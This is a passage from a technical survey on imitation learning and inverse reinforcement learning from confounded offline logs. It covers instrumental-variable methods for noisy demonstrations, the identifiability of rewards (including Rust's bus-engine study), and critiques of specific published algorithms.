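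The simulated clinic had four health states, three treatments and a hidden risk profile, high or low, that stayed fixed for nine hours. The corrected model predicted the distribution of health states better than an uncorrected one from the second hour on. The policy learned with the corrected model had an estimated return about 1.4 per cent higher, based on 1,000 episodes.

These results don't confirm the theorem because the clinic can't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires an invertible matrix that relates the previous health state to the current combination of health state and risk profile. There are four health states but eight combinations, so the matrix isn't square. The same mismatch arises for any context with at least two values. Using several past states as one proxy would provide more values, but those states would still have to be informative enough about the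 risk profile.

### Differences between demonstrators

Experts who behave differently can provide another source of variation. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) studies this for logs such as videos, where the actions are missing but each trajectory is labelled with its demonstrator. In the paper's example, a television changes channel, and one video isn't enough to tell whether the set is faulty or somebody has a remote control. If the channel changes at different rates for different viewers, and the viewers affect the set only through the remote, their choices must be responsible.

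With o for the current observation, o′ for the next, a for the hidden action and e for the demonstrator, the log gives

P(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ P(o′ | o, a) π_e(a | o).

With one demonstrator, many solutions fit the observations. If the next observation is 1 or 2 with equal probability, two equally common actions might each determine it, or they might lead to 1 with probabilities of ¾ and ¼. Schur proves that if the demonstrators differ enough, the actions' effects and every demonstrator's policy are identifiable, apart from the names of the actions. Among the solutions that fit, one chooses the one whose action effects are least spread out. If the effects vary continuously over a connected space of observations, the names are consistent across all observations, and a few labelled actions are enough to determine them.

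"Sufficiently different" is a strong condition because it implies that, for every action in every state, some demonstrator never takes it. With two actions, one demonstrator must always take the first and another must always take the second. Suppose instead that two demonstrators take the first action 90 and 10 per cent of the time, and that the first action always leads to observation 1 and the second never does. The least spread-out solution would then be wrong. In it, the actions lead to observation 1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each demonstrator always takes the same action.

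The theorem recovers hidden actions, not private information. It also assumes no confounding, meaning that a demonstrator's identity affects the next observation only through the action. That assumption fails if one physician treats frailer patients than another, since their patients would then fare differently even on the same dose.

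## Separating the expert's intention from noise the expert did not see

So far we have assumed that the log records what the expert chose to do, but it often records what happened instead. For example, a drone's log contains the heading it flew, which depends on the wind as well as on the pilot. Neither the pilot nor the imitator can predict the next gust, so the wind is hidden from both of them and is not the pilot's private information.

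*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, by Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, deals with logs that have some hidden variables the expert saw and others the expert did not. In its airline example, experts who know about seasons and events set only a profit margin. Operating costs they don't know about then change the final price, and the log contains only that price.

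| Task | Only the expert knows | Neither expert nor imitator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing airline tickets | Seasonal patterns and events | Fluctuating fuel and other costs |
| Flying a drone | The map of a no-fly zone | Wind |
| Driving | A hazard on the road | Small hills |

The imitator should respond to the expert's private information as well as it can, but it shouldn't reproduce the noise. If it copies a swerve that the wind caused, its own steering will produce the swerve, and the wind will still disturb it as well.

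Noise that affects only the action does little harm, because it averages out over many similar situations. Noise that affects both the action and the recorded state is more harmful. For example, a gust that turns a drone to the left also leaves it further to the left, so in the log, drones that are too far left tend to be turning left.

### Instrumental variables

Let s be the drone's distance from its course and x its change of heading. Suppose that

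s = z + n and x = −0.5s + n,

where n is a gust and z is everything else that moved the drone off course. The two are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The pilot always steers back by half the distance, but an ordinary regression of x on s gives a slope of

Cov(s, x) / Var(s) = (−0.5 × 2 + 1) / 2 = 0.

The gusts exactly cancel the pilot's corrections, so behavioral cloning learns a policy that ignores the drone's position. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around this wrong estimate.

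If the log also contains z, there is a way out:

Cov(z, x) / Cov(z, s) = −0.5 / 1 = −0.5.

When z rises by one unit, the distance rises by one unit and the heading changes by −0.5. The gusts are unrelated to z, so they average out in both comparisons.

Here z is an instrumental variable, or instrument. It has to meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the noise.
- It affects the action only through the state.
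- It does affect the state.

If the policy π need not be linear, one looks for a π that satisfies E[x − π(s) | z] = 0 at every value of z. As Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models*, the solution is unique under the same completeness condition as for proxies, with s in place of the hidden variable.

This result requires the assumption that the noise is added to the action. Do-calculus alone would not give it, because n is a hidden common cause of s and x.

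### Past states as instruments

A drone's log does not record the instrument z, so Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) use an earlier state as the instrument in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*. Others had already used past states this way in reinforcement learning, and this paper extended the idea to imitation learning.

In their model each gust affects two actions in a row:

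xₜ = π_E(sₜ) + nₜ + nₜ₋₁.

The gust nₜ₋₁ also disturbed the previous action and therefore the current state. But the previous state, sₜ₋₁, came before that gust and is independent of it. It affects the current state through the drone's motion. Under the Markov assumption, the pilot responds only to the current state, so sₜ₋₁ affects the current action only through that state. It therefore meets all three conditions.

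Suppose the pilot again corrects half the distance, each action moves the drone by the action's value (sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₁), and the gusts are independent with variance 1. In this calculation, which is not in the paper, cloning gives a slope of −0.25 and the instrument gives the correct −0.5. When the clone flies in the same wind, its average squared distance from the course is 8, compared with the pilot's 4.

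Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms. ResiduIL trains a policy against an adversary that tries to predict the policy's errors from the previous state alone, and the policy changes until the adversary can't. DoubIL needs a simulator. It simulates a new current state from each logged previous state, with a fresh gust in place of the one that disturbed the logged action, then fits a policy to the simulated states and the logged actions.

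DoubIL is flawed as printed because it compares each action with the policy's output for a single simulated state, while the condition on π requires first averaging that output over many simulated states. In the one-step drone example, this gives a slope of −0.5/2 = −0.25, half the correct value. Even so, both algorithms did better than cloning in a simulated lunar lander and two simulated running robots, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert's performance in the robot tasks.

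Subtracting the instrumental policy from the cloned policy also estimates the average noise in each state. In the one-step example, the difference is 0 − (−0.5s) = 0.5s, so drones far from their course have usually met a strong gust. A large difference in a large log suggests that noise has confounded the log, though an invalid instrument could also produce a difference.

A past state is not a valid instrument if the expert also responds directly to the past. For example, a pilot who avoids abrupt changes of heading bases each action partly on the previous one, so the previous state affects the current action through the previous action as well as through the current state. *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (2022) treats the general case of an outcome that depends on its own previous value. It estimates that dependence along with the effect of interest, which requires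 instruments that vary in enough different ways.

### When the expert also has private information

Shao and colleagues add private information uₜ to this model:

xₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + nₜ,

where the noise nₜ averages zero. As before, the imitator's target is the expert's average intention given the history:

π_h(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, uₜ) | hₜ].

Cloning with the history misses this target, because

E[xₜ | hₜ] = π_h(hₜ) + E[nₜ | hₜ],

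and the last term isn't zero if the noise has already affected states or actions in the history.

The next assumption is that the noise has a horizon k, beyond which it no longer matters. Let hₜ₋ₖ be the history up to k steps ago. Averaging both sides over everything that has happened since then gives

E[xₜ | hₜ₋ₖ] = E[π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] + E[nₜ | hₜ₋ₖ].

If the old history says nothing about today's noise, the last term is zero and

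E[xₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

The old history is now the instrument. It also carries information about the private variable, if that variable changes slowly enough.

The DML-IL algorithm first trains a "roll-out" model that takes a history ending k steps ago and generates what might have followed. It then trains a policy to match the expert's actions on the generated histories, in which the original noise no longer links the state to the action. A fuller version trains the two models on different parts of the log, which reduces bias. The printed loss has the same flaw as DoubIL's because it compares actions with single generated histories.

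### How independent the noise has to be

Shao and colleagues state the assumption that nₜ and nₜ₋ₖ are independent. That isn't enough, because the derivation requires nₜ to have mean zero given all of hₜ₋ₖ.

Suppose the environment draws two independent noise values at the start of an episode and uses one on odd steps and the other on even steps. Noise values one step apart are independent, so k = 1 satisfies the stated assumption. But the current noise equals the noise from two steps ago, whose effects are in the history. The example also contradicts the paper's claim that any overestimate of k is safe, since k = 2 fails.

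Independence between every pair of steps wouldn't be enough either. Let n₁ and n₂ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let n₃ = n₁n₂. Any two of the three are independent, but the first two together determine the third.

The safe assumption is that the current noise is independent of the entire history up to k steps ago, taken together. The noise in the paper's experiments satisfies this assumption because it is a moving average of k independent draws.

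Real noise may not become independent beyond a fixed horizon. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, justifies the horizon by arguing that the effect of wind fades and that past costs eventually become known. But an effect can fade without becoming independent. If the wind's correlation from one step to the next is 0.8, it is still about 0.11 after ten steps. And knowing past costs helps only if the experts then adjust for them, so that only unexpected costs remain as noise.

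### Whether the equation has one solution

Even with the right kind of noise, the equation doesn't single out π_h. The cloned policy E[xₜ | hₜ] also satisfies it, because averaging over the full history and then over the older part gives the same result as averaging over the older part directly:

E[xₜ − E[xₜ | hₜ] | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

DML-IL was meant to avoid this policy. Completeness fails because the learned policy takes the instrument and everything after it as input. Swamy and colleagues don't have this problem, because their policy takes only the current state as input and the instrument is a different variable.

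Identifying π_h therefore requires a policy class in which no other policy satisfies the equation. Shao and colleagues impose this restriction only indirectly, through a quantity in their performance bound that must be finite. A neural network flexible enough to represent both π_h and the cloned policy could converge to either.

### What the method recovers

Even if all the assumptions hold, the method recovers only the expert's average intention, which can be an action the expert would never take. Suppose a no-fly zone lies straight ahead, and the pilot's map shows the way round it, which is on the left in half of the flights and on the right in the other half. If the history doesn't indicate which side, the average intention is to fly straight into the zone.

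Latching also remains possible, since the average still refers to histories that the expert produced.

Shao and colleagues bound the expert's lead over the learned policy by

T²(c ε ν + 2δ).

The terms have the following meanings:

- T is the number of steps. It is squared because a mistake at any step can affect all the later ones.
- ε is the learned policy's error in the equation.
- ν, the "ill-posedness", is the largest possible ratio between a policy's distance from the expert's and its error in the equation. A weak instrument makes it large.
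- c measures how much a small change in the intended action alters the distribution of actual actions. It is ½ for standard normal noise.
- δ measures the uncertainty about the private information that remains once the history is known.

In the drone example with two-step gusts, older states are much weaker instruments. If the gusts are normally distributed and the policy is linear, ν is about 1.3 when the instrument is the previous state. It doubles with each further step back, reaching about 680 for the state ten steps back.

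When the expert has private information, ν can be infinite. The average intention π_h satisfies the equation with zero error, but it differs from the expert's actual intention unless the history fully reveals that intention. If π_h is among the policies considered, ν is therefore infinite in the case the method was designed for, and the bound gives no guarantee.

Even where ν is finite, the bound is loose. With 500 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the expert's lead can't exceed 500 anyway, so the bound is informative only if the expression in brackets is below 0.002.

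### Tickets and running robots

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the bound is. Each imitator learned from 40 trajectories of 500 steps. In the ticket-pricing simulation, the seasonal demand known to the expert changed over about 30 steps, and the hidden costs affected both the recorded profit and the price.

Cloning got little more reward than a random policy, with or without the history. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but had no information about the season, so its reward was middling. DML-IL came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. With a horizon of 20 steps, it did about as well as ResiduIL, because a history that ends 20 steps ago gives little information about the current season.

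The ranking was the same for three simulated robots, Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper, which had to run at a changing target speed that only the expert knew. The experimenters rescaled each robot's recorded position according to the target speed so that the target could be inferred. A real log might not contain such a clue. Two other algorithms for solving the same equation failed to learn a good policy for Ant.

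Shao and colleagues also tested what happens if the user underestimates the horizon, which was actually 10 steps. A score of 0 means performance equal to a random policy, and 1 means performance equal to an expert undisturbed by noise.

| Horizon given to DML-IL | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
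| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In Half Cheetah, performance holds up when the assumed horizon is off by four steps and then drops abruptly, while in ticket pricing it gets worse from the start. Someone who doesn't know the true horizon can't tell which pattern applies, and setting the horizon too large weakens the instrument.

### Testing whether an instrument is valid

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) let a hidden variable affect any number of consecutive actions and try to find that number, the horizon, from the log. When they made each hidden variable affect three actions instead of two, DoubIL and ResiduIL performed significantly worse because the previous state was no longer a valid instrument.

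The drone example shows why. If each gust affects three actions, cloning gives a slope of −0.16, using the previous state gives −0.34, and only using the state two steps back gives −0.5.

The proposed test considers one past state at a time, starting with the most recent:

1. Treat the candidate as an instrument and find the policy that solves the equation.
2. Subtract that policy's output from the logged actions.
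3. Check whether the remainder is fully independent of the candidate. If it is, accept the candidate, and otherwise go one step further back.

The equation guarantees only that the remainder averages zero at each value of the candidate instrument. If the candidate is valid, the remainder is pure noise and independent of it, but if the candidate is invalid, the remainder usually still depends on it in some way, for instance by varying more at some values than at others.

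The test fails if all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed. Uncorrelated variables are then independent, so every candidate passes. In the drone example with normal gusts, the test would accept the previous state and the wrong slope of −0.34. Zeng and colleagues prove that the test works for linear models if some of the noise isn't normal. For nonlinear models, they assume that a wrong policy always leaves a dependence between the remainder and the candidate, which comes close to assuming that the test works.

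Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Guo and colleagues, who develop a more general form of the test, cite a 2021 proof that data alone can't establish an instrument's validity when the variable it shifts is continuous, as most states in robotics are.

In simulations with the lunar lander and two robots, the test picked the right state more than 80 per cent of the time for every noise distribution tried, given enough trajectories. With a small log, an independence test may miss a real dependence, and the procedure then stops too early and accepts an invalid instrument. The learned policies also beat DoubIL and ResiduIL, but those methods used the previous state, which the experiments were designed to make an invalid instrument. Giving those methods the correct horizon would have shown how much performance is lost by estimating it.

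### Noise that does not add

The assumption that noise adds to the action is plausible for a drone, which wind displaces by roughly the same amount whatever the pilot intended, and for costs, which add up in money. It is much less plausible in medicine. Suppose a shortage cancels half of the treatments a physician orders but never causes one the physician didn't order. The noise then depends on the intention. No instrument can distinguish this physician from one who orders treatment for a random half of the same patients and has every order filled, because both produce the same log.

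Shao and colleagues say their method may not suit healthcare, where "non-linear confounding is typical." They defend the additivity assumption by arguing that the effect is generally not identifiable without it or some other assumption, and that it applies only to the action, so the noise may affect the state in any way.

The reply is right about identifiability, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to hold in a hospital. Without the assumption, one can only calculate bounds, as when the private information is new at every step. A hospital avoids this problem if it logs the physician's order separately from the treatment given, because the order records the intention.

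## Recovering the reward

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, even if the log records exactly what the expert intended and the imitator sees everything the expert saw. Private information can reduce or increase this ambiguity.

### Why perfect data leave the reward open

A constant reward explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, worked out which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state their theorem for a policy π that never randomises and a reward R that depends only on the state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action x,

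(P_π − Pₓ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and Pₓ are the transition probability matrices under the policy and under action x, and I is the identity matrix. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R contains the policy's total discounted reward from each state. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the policy lead to better states on average. R = 0 always satisfies it, and in general so do infinitely many other rewards.

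Some of these differences are harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment, so Amin and Singh treat it as a change of units. The harmful differences are between rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the logged environment but different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can watch the agent under any transition probabilities needs only a small number of experiments to remove this second ambiguity, but someone with an existing log can't run those experiments.

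An expert who always takes the best action reveals little, because the log shows which action is best but not by how much. Behaviour that varies is more informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore assume "entropy regularisation", which means that the expert maximises

E Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, xₜ) − λ log π(xₜ | sₜ)].

The second term is a bonus for being unpredictable, and λ sets its size. Let V(s) be the most that the expert can expect from state s onwards, including the bonuses, and let

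Q(s, x) = R(s, x) + γ Σ T(s, x, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. The best policy is then

π(x | s) = exp{[Q(s, x) − V(s)] / λ},

so the expert takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s, x) = λ log π(x | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s, x, s′) V(s′).

An unlimited log determines π and, if nothing confounds the transitions, T, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V in the formula for R with any function v of the state gives a reward that makes π optimal. Substituting this reward into the definition of Q cancels the next-state terms and leaves Q(s, x) = λ log π(x | s) + v(s), and an expert with those values follows π.

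Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one value of v for each state.

The log doesn't reveal λ either, since doubling both λ and R leaves behaviour unchanged. From here on, λ is 1.

### One log, two motives

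The arbitrary function can hide a difference that matters. Suppose a physician decides at each visit whether a patient will be on a drug until the next visit. The recorded state is whether the patient is on the drug now, and the discount factor is 0.9. In both states the physician prescribes the drug 73 per cent of the time, so prescribing must be worth log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, more than not prescribing. Two of the many rewards that fit are:

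- Prescribing pays 1 in itself, perhaps because the physician likes to be seen to act.
- Prescribing pays nothing in itself, but every visit by a patient who is already on the drug pays 1.11. Prescribing today secures that payment at the next visit, and 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.

The table shows how often each physician would prescribe if something changed. (The example and its numbers are not from the papers.)

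| Situation | Likes prescribing | Likes patients to be on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| As in the log | 73% | 73% |
| The physician cares less about the future (discount factor 0.5) | 73% | 64% |
| The pharmacy stops filling the prescriptions | 73% | 50% |
| Last visit, after which nothing counts | 73% | 50% |

Data from any of the last three rows would distinguish the two motives. More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that if two experts share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities, their policies together identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the two problems are "value-distinguishing". This condition requires actions to have sufficiently varied effects on the next state. For example, if the physician's decisions had no effect on the next state, changing the discount factor would not change any decision, so it would reveal nothing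 about the reward.

The theorem also assumes that both discount factors are known and that both demonstrators have the same reward. But two physicians who discount the future differently may well also want different outcomes.

The last row comes from another result in the same paper. In an episode of known length, an expert's behaviour changes as the end approaches and future rewards matter less. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward function is the same at every step, the terminal reward is known, and different action sequences spread the expert's time over the states in enough different ways.

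People usually have just one expert in one environment, so they restrict the reward by assumption instead. Economists often set the reward of one action to 0 in every state. If that action is "don't prescribe", they conclude that the physician likes prescribing. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can recover a reward only by assuming that it depends on the state alone. On the same log, that assumption implies that the physician likes patients to be on the drug.

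In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) calls the economists' choice a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true for fitting the log, because some reward with a 0 in the required places always fits. But for a physician with the second motive, the reward for not prescribing is 1.11 when the patient is already on the drug and 0 otherwise. An analyst who sets both to 0 would wrongly predict that this physician keeps prescribing at the same rate after the pharmacy stops filling the prescriptions.

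### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

In all of the work above, the expert had no private information. One kind of private information makes the reward easier to recover. The classic example is the bus depot that Hu and Shum also used. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust tried to infer the costs behind those decisions from ten years of monthly records on 104 buses.

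If mileage were all that mattered, the best rule would be to replace each engine once it passed a fixed mileage, but Zurcher replaced engines at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust explains this variation by supposing that Zurcher saw something the records omit. He objects that treating it as random error would be inconsistent with the analysis's starting assumption that Zurcher chooses optimally.

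In the model, each action's payoff includes a payoff shock ε(x), a temporary addition that only the expert sees. For example, a free bay in the workshop might make it cheaper to replace an engine this month. The expert takes the action x with the highest Q(s, x) + ε(x).

Rust's central assumption, conditional independence, is that

P(s′, ε′ | s, ε, x) = P(ε′ | s′) P(s′ | s, x).

The first factor is a Markov assumption that the next shocks depend on the past only through the next recorded state, so a shock can't persist on its own. The second is the assumption that the next recorded state depends on the current state and action but not on the current shocks. This is partly a causal claim, since it rules out confounding of the transitions. One can therefore estimate T directly from the log, and the shocks confound only the reward. A free workshop bay satisfies both assumptions, but frailty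 satisfies neither because it lasts and affects the patient's later health.

Two further assumptions, that the shocks add to the payoff and that they follow a known distribution, are neither Markov nor causal. Rust uses the extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, which gives the same formula for π as entropy regularisation. Kang proves that the two models share all their equations if the shocks have mean zero and standard scale and λ is 1. No log of states and actions can therefore distinguish an expert who reacts to private shocks from one who gets a bonus for being unpredictable.

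Rust points out that without the shocks, the records would reveal only one number about replacement, the cutoff mileage, which can determine at most one parameter of the cost function. Because of the shocks, Zurcher sometimes keeps and sometimes replaces an engine at any given mileage, and how often he replaces it shows how close the decision was.

### From choice frequencies to rewards

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, prove that one can convert choice frequencies into differences in value whenever the distribution of the shocks is known. With extreme-value shocks, the Hotz–Miller inversion is

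Q(s, x) − Q(s, x′) = log π(x | s) − log π(x′ | s).

Choice shares of 73 and 27 per cent thus imply a difference in value of about 1. The spread of the shocks sets the unit, and the estimate also depends on the shape of their distribution. If the difference between the two shocks were normally distributed with the same variance, the same shares would imply a difference in value of 1.11. For an action that the expert takes 99.9 per cent of the time, the original distribution gives 6.9 and the normal distribution gives 5.6.

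A difference in Q still mixes the immediate reward with the future. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determine exactly what one has to fix in advance to separate them:

- the discount factor;
- the distribution of the shocks;
- the expert's present and future preferences for one reference action, in every state.

Once these are fixed, exactly one reward fits the log. Fixing them differently gives another reward that fits equally well. For example, an expert who plans ahead can produce the same log as one who ignores the future and has a different reward.

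Kang sets out the calculation for a reference action x₀ whose reward is 0 in every state:

1. Solve V(s) = −log π(x₀ | s) + γ Σ T(s, x₀, s′) V(s′) for V.
2. Compute Q(s, x) = V(s) + log π(x | s) for each action.
3. Subtract the future: R(s, x) = Q(s, x) − γ Σ T(s, x, s′) V(s′).

In the prescribing example, with "don't prescribe" as the reference action, V is the same in both states, so V = 1.31 + 0.9V and V is about 13.1. The Q-value of prescribing is 13.1 − 0.3 = 12.8, of which 0.9 × 13.1 = 11.8 is discounted future value. Subtracting this leaves a reward of 1 for prescribing.

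The credibility of the result depends mostly on the reference action. For Zurcher, replacement is a good choice because a new engine costs about the same whatever the mileage on the old one. The depot also supplied figures for replacement costs, which averaged $8,062, and Rust used them to help estimate unrecorded costs, such as the loss of customers' goodwill after a breakdown. It's hard to think of an equally good reference action for a physician. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but its consequences surely differ between sick and healthy patients.

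The discount factor can sometimes be inferred from the demonstrations. Magnac and Thesmar define an action's "current value" as the gain from taking it now and the reference action next, over taking the reference action both times. If an action is known to have the same current value in two states, any difference in how often the expert takes it there must come from the choices the expert expects to have later. This difference generally identifies the discount factor.

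Magnac and Thesmar also find that a known final date adds little by itself. This differs from the result of Cao and colleagues about episodes of known length because Magnac and Thesmar let rewards change from one date to the next, while Cao and colleagues hold them constant.

### What newer estimators add

For a long time the main obstacle was computation. Rust's method solves the expert's planning problem again for every candidate reward, and each evaluation took about four minutes on an IBM PC of the time. Hotz and Miller's inversion avoids this by inferring the differences in value from the choice frequencies. They applied it to couples' choice of contraception, where the number of possible family histories made the older approach computationally impractical.

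Both approaches need estimates of the transition probabilities, which are hard to get when the state has many variables. An obvious shortcut is to use the next state in the log in place of an average over next states, and to choose Q so as to minimise the squared error in its defining equation. Kang shows why this fails. For each state and action, the expected squared error is

(true error)² + γ² Var[V(s′)].

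The second term depends on the candidate Q, so minimising the total favours candidates under which the next state makes little difference. More data won't remove this bias, but sampling two independent next states from the same state and action would. Logs rarely contain such pairs.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, correct this bias without estimating transition probabilities. Their method also works with neural networks, so the reward need not be a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops statistical inference for rewards and transitions of flexible form, but still assumes extreme-value shocks.

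These gains are useful to anyone with a large log, but they concern estimation rather than identification, so the user still has to supply what Magnac and Thesmar list. A method that learns directly from logged next states also absorbs any confounding in them, and it produces no transition table that someone could check for plausibility.

### Knowing the reward without matching the expert

Recovering the reward doesn't make the expert's performance imitable. Suppose two actions have equal rewards of 0, and each gets an independent extreme-value shock with mean zero. The expert takes whichever action has the larger shock and earns

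E[max(ε₀, ε₁)] = log 2 ≈ 0.69

on average. The imitator's action is independent of the shocks, so it earns 0 whatever it does. Under Rust's assumptions the log correctly shows that the two rewards are equal, and no imitator can come within 0.69 of the expert. The π-backdoor test gives the same warning.

In a single decision, the expert earns log Σ exp R(s, x), summed over actions, and an imitator that always takes action x earns R(s, x). The shortfall is the difference, −log π(x | s), which one can compute from the logged demonstrations. The table applies this formula to a decision that the expert makes one way 73 per cent of the time and the other way 27 per cent of the time.

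| Imitator | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Always takes the expert's more frequent action | 0.31 |
| Copies the expert's frequencies | 0.58 |
| Always takes the expert's less frequent action | 1.31 |

The clone, which copies the expert's action frequencies, does worse than an imitator that uses the recovered reward to pick the better action, because it reproduces the expert's variation without the reasons for it. Its shortfall equals the entropy of the expert's choice.

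The shocks don't affect transitions, so over a longer task the clone visits the same states as the expert and its losses add up. With two equal actions at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, the total loss is 6.9.

An imitator incurs these losses only if the expert was responding to private shocks. An expert whose actions vary because of an entropy bonus has no private information, and a clone matches that expert exactly. The two kinds of expert produce the same log, so even someone who has recovered the reward needs outside knowledge to tell how far an imitator will fall short.

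### When two kinds of patient look like indifference

Rust's assumption fails if the private information persists from one decision to the next. Suppose drug A is better than drug B by 2 for half of a physician's patients and worse by 2 for the other half. The physician knows each patient's type and also responds to fresh shocks, so patients of the first type get drug A 88 per cent of the time and patients of the second type get it 12 per cent of the time. If the log doesn't record the type, the pooled share is 50 per cent and the inversion gives a difference of 0. That implies the physician is indifferent between the drugs, although the physician has a strong preference for each patient.

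The pooled estimate also understates how much reward the imitator misses. If the better drug gives a reward of 1 and the worse one −1, the physician earns log(e + 1/e) ≈ 1.13 per decision. An analyst who believed the physician was indifferent between the drugs would expect the physician to earn 0.69. An imitator that knows neither the type nor the shocks earns 0.

One can detect the mistake by comparing repeated visits. If shocks were drawn anew at each visit and there were no types, a patient would get the same drug at two visits half the time, but with these two types it happens 79 per cent of the time. If there are enough visits to recover the types and how the physician treats each of them, one can apply the inversion to each type separately.

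Magnac and Thesmar show that short records can leave the behaviour of one type almost arbitrary, even with only two actions and two types, the reference action's reward set to 0, and the discount factor and shock distribution fixed. They restore identification over three periods by assuming that the type adds a constant to the other action's reward, that it no longer affects rewards by the third period, and that the share of each type is known. The third-period assumption might suit a career choice that eventually stops depending on family background, but it doesn't suit medical records where a patient's frailty still matters at the third visit.

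*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives an example in which pooling makes correct decisions look like mistakes. Patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, do best on treatment A, and the rest do best on treatment B. The doctors always choose correctly, but the log omits blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could yield a reward under which B is better for everyone and a quarter of the doctors' decisions are wrong. Under Rust's model, the same data would imply that B's value exceeds A's by log 3, or about 1.1, and that transient shocks tipped the choice to A a quarter of the time.

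Benac and colleagues ask how much missing information it would take to make the experts look optimal, rather than choosing between these explanations. They fit one reward to all the episodes, then hold it fixed and look for the smallest additions to each episode's reward that bring the logged actions close to optimal. In tests on navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment and intensive-care data, the additions were larger when more information was missing, and omitting unimportant features had little effect.

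The result measures the size of the gap but doesn't identify what is missing. It also depends on trusting the experts, as Benac and colleagues acknowledge. Large enough additions can explain any log, including one produced by doctors who made mistakes, so the method can't show whether the doctors were right.

### When the shock also affects what happens next

The other part of Rust's assumption fails if private information affects the next state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) models logs in which the same noise, drawn anew at each step, affects the action, the reward and the next state. The step that subtracts expected future value from Q to recover the reward then uses the wrong transition probabilities.

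Suppose a hospital physician decides each day whether to discharge a patient. Discharging frees a bed, which is worth 2, and a relapse lowers future value by 4. Half the patients look well that day and would never relapse. The other half look ill and would certainly relapse if discharged, but nobody relapses while in hospital. The log doesn't record how patients look.

For patients who look well, the reward for discharging is 2 higher than for keeping, and the physician discharges 88 per cent of them. For patients who look poorly, it is 2 lower, and the physician discharges 12 per cent. The overall discharge rate is 50 per cent, so the inversion gives a reward difference of 0 between discharging and keeping.

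To get the reward for discharging, the analyst has to add back the expected cost of a relapse. In the log, only 12 per cent of discharged patients relapse, because the physician chose them well, so the estimated reward is 0.12 × 4 = 0.48, about a quarter of the true value. If patients were discharged at random, half would relapse, and the estimate would be 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is correct. An analyst who relies on the logged relapse rate underestimates how much the physician values a free bed, because that rate doesn't show how dangerous discharge would be without the physician's judgment.

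The interventional probability gives exactly the right answer here only because the example is symmetrical. In general, the inversion also introduces an error, because it treats a mixture of two different decisions as one decision. The log also doesn't contain the interventional probability. Putting the bounds for fresh private information into the same formula gives a reward for discharging between about −1.8 and 2.2, so even its sign is uncertain.

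### When the expert acts on a belief

Often the expert doesn't know the hidden variable either but has a private belief about it. The reward and the belief can then trade off against each other. Suppose a physician thinks that an infection is bacterial with probability p. An antibiotic brings a benefit b if it is and has a cost of 1 in any case, so prescribing is better than not prescribing by

p × b − 1.

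A physician with p = 0.2 and b = 10 gets a difference of 1, and so does one with p = 0.5 and b = 4. Both prescribe 73 per cent of the time. The first thinks bacterial infections are uncommon and very important to treat, while the second thinks they are common and less important to treat.

Magnac and Thesmar exclude this problem by assuming "perfect expectations", meaning that the expert's beliefs equal the true probabilities given the state. They call this assumption "quite a strong" one. If it held and the log showed which infections turned out to be bacterial, one could measure p and solve for b. But a physician who has examined the patients should have different beliefs about patients with the same records, and one can't infer those beliefs from the average rate among those patients.

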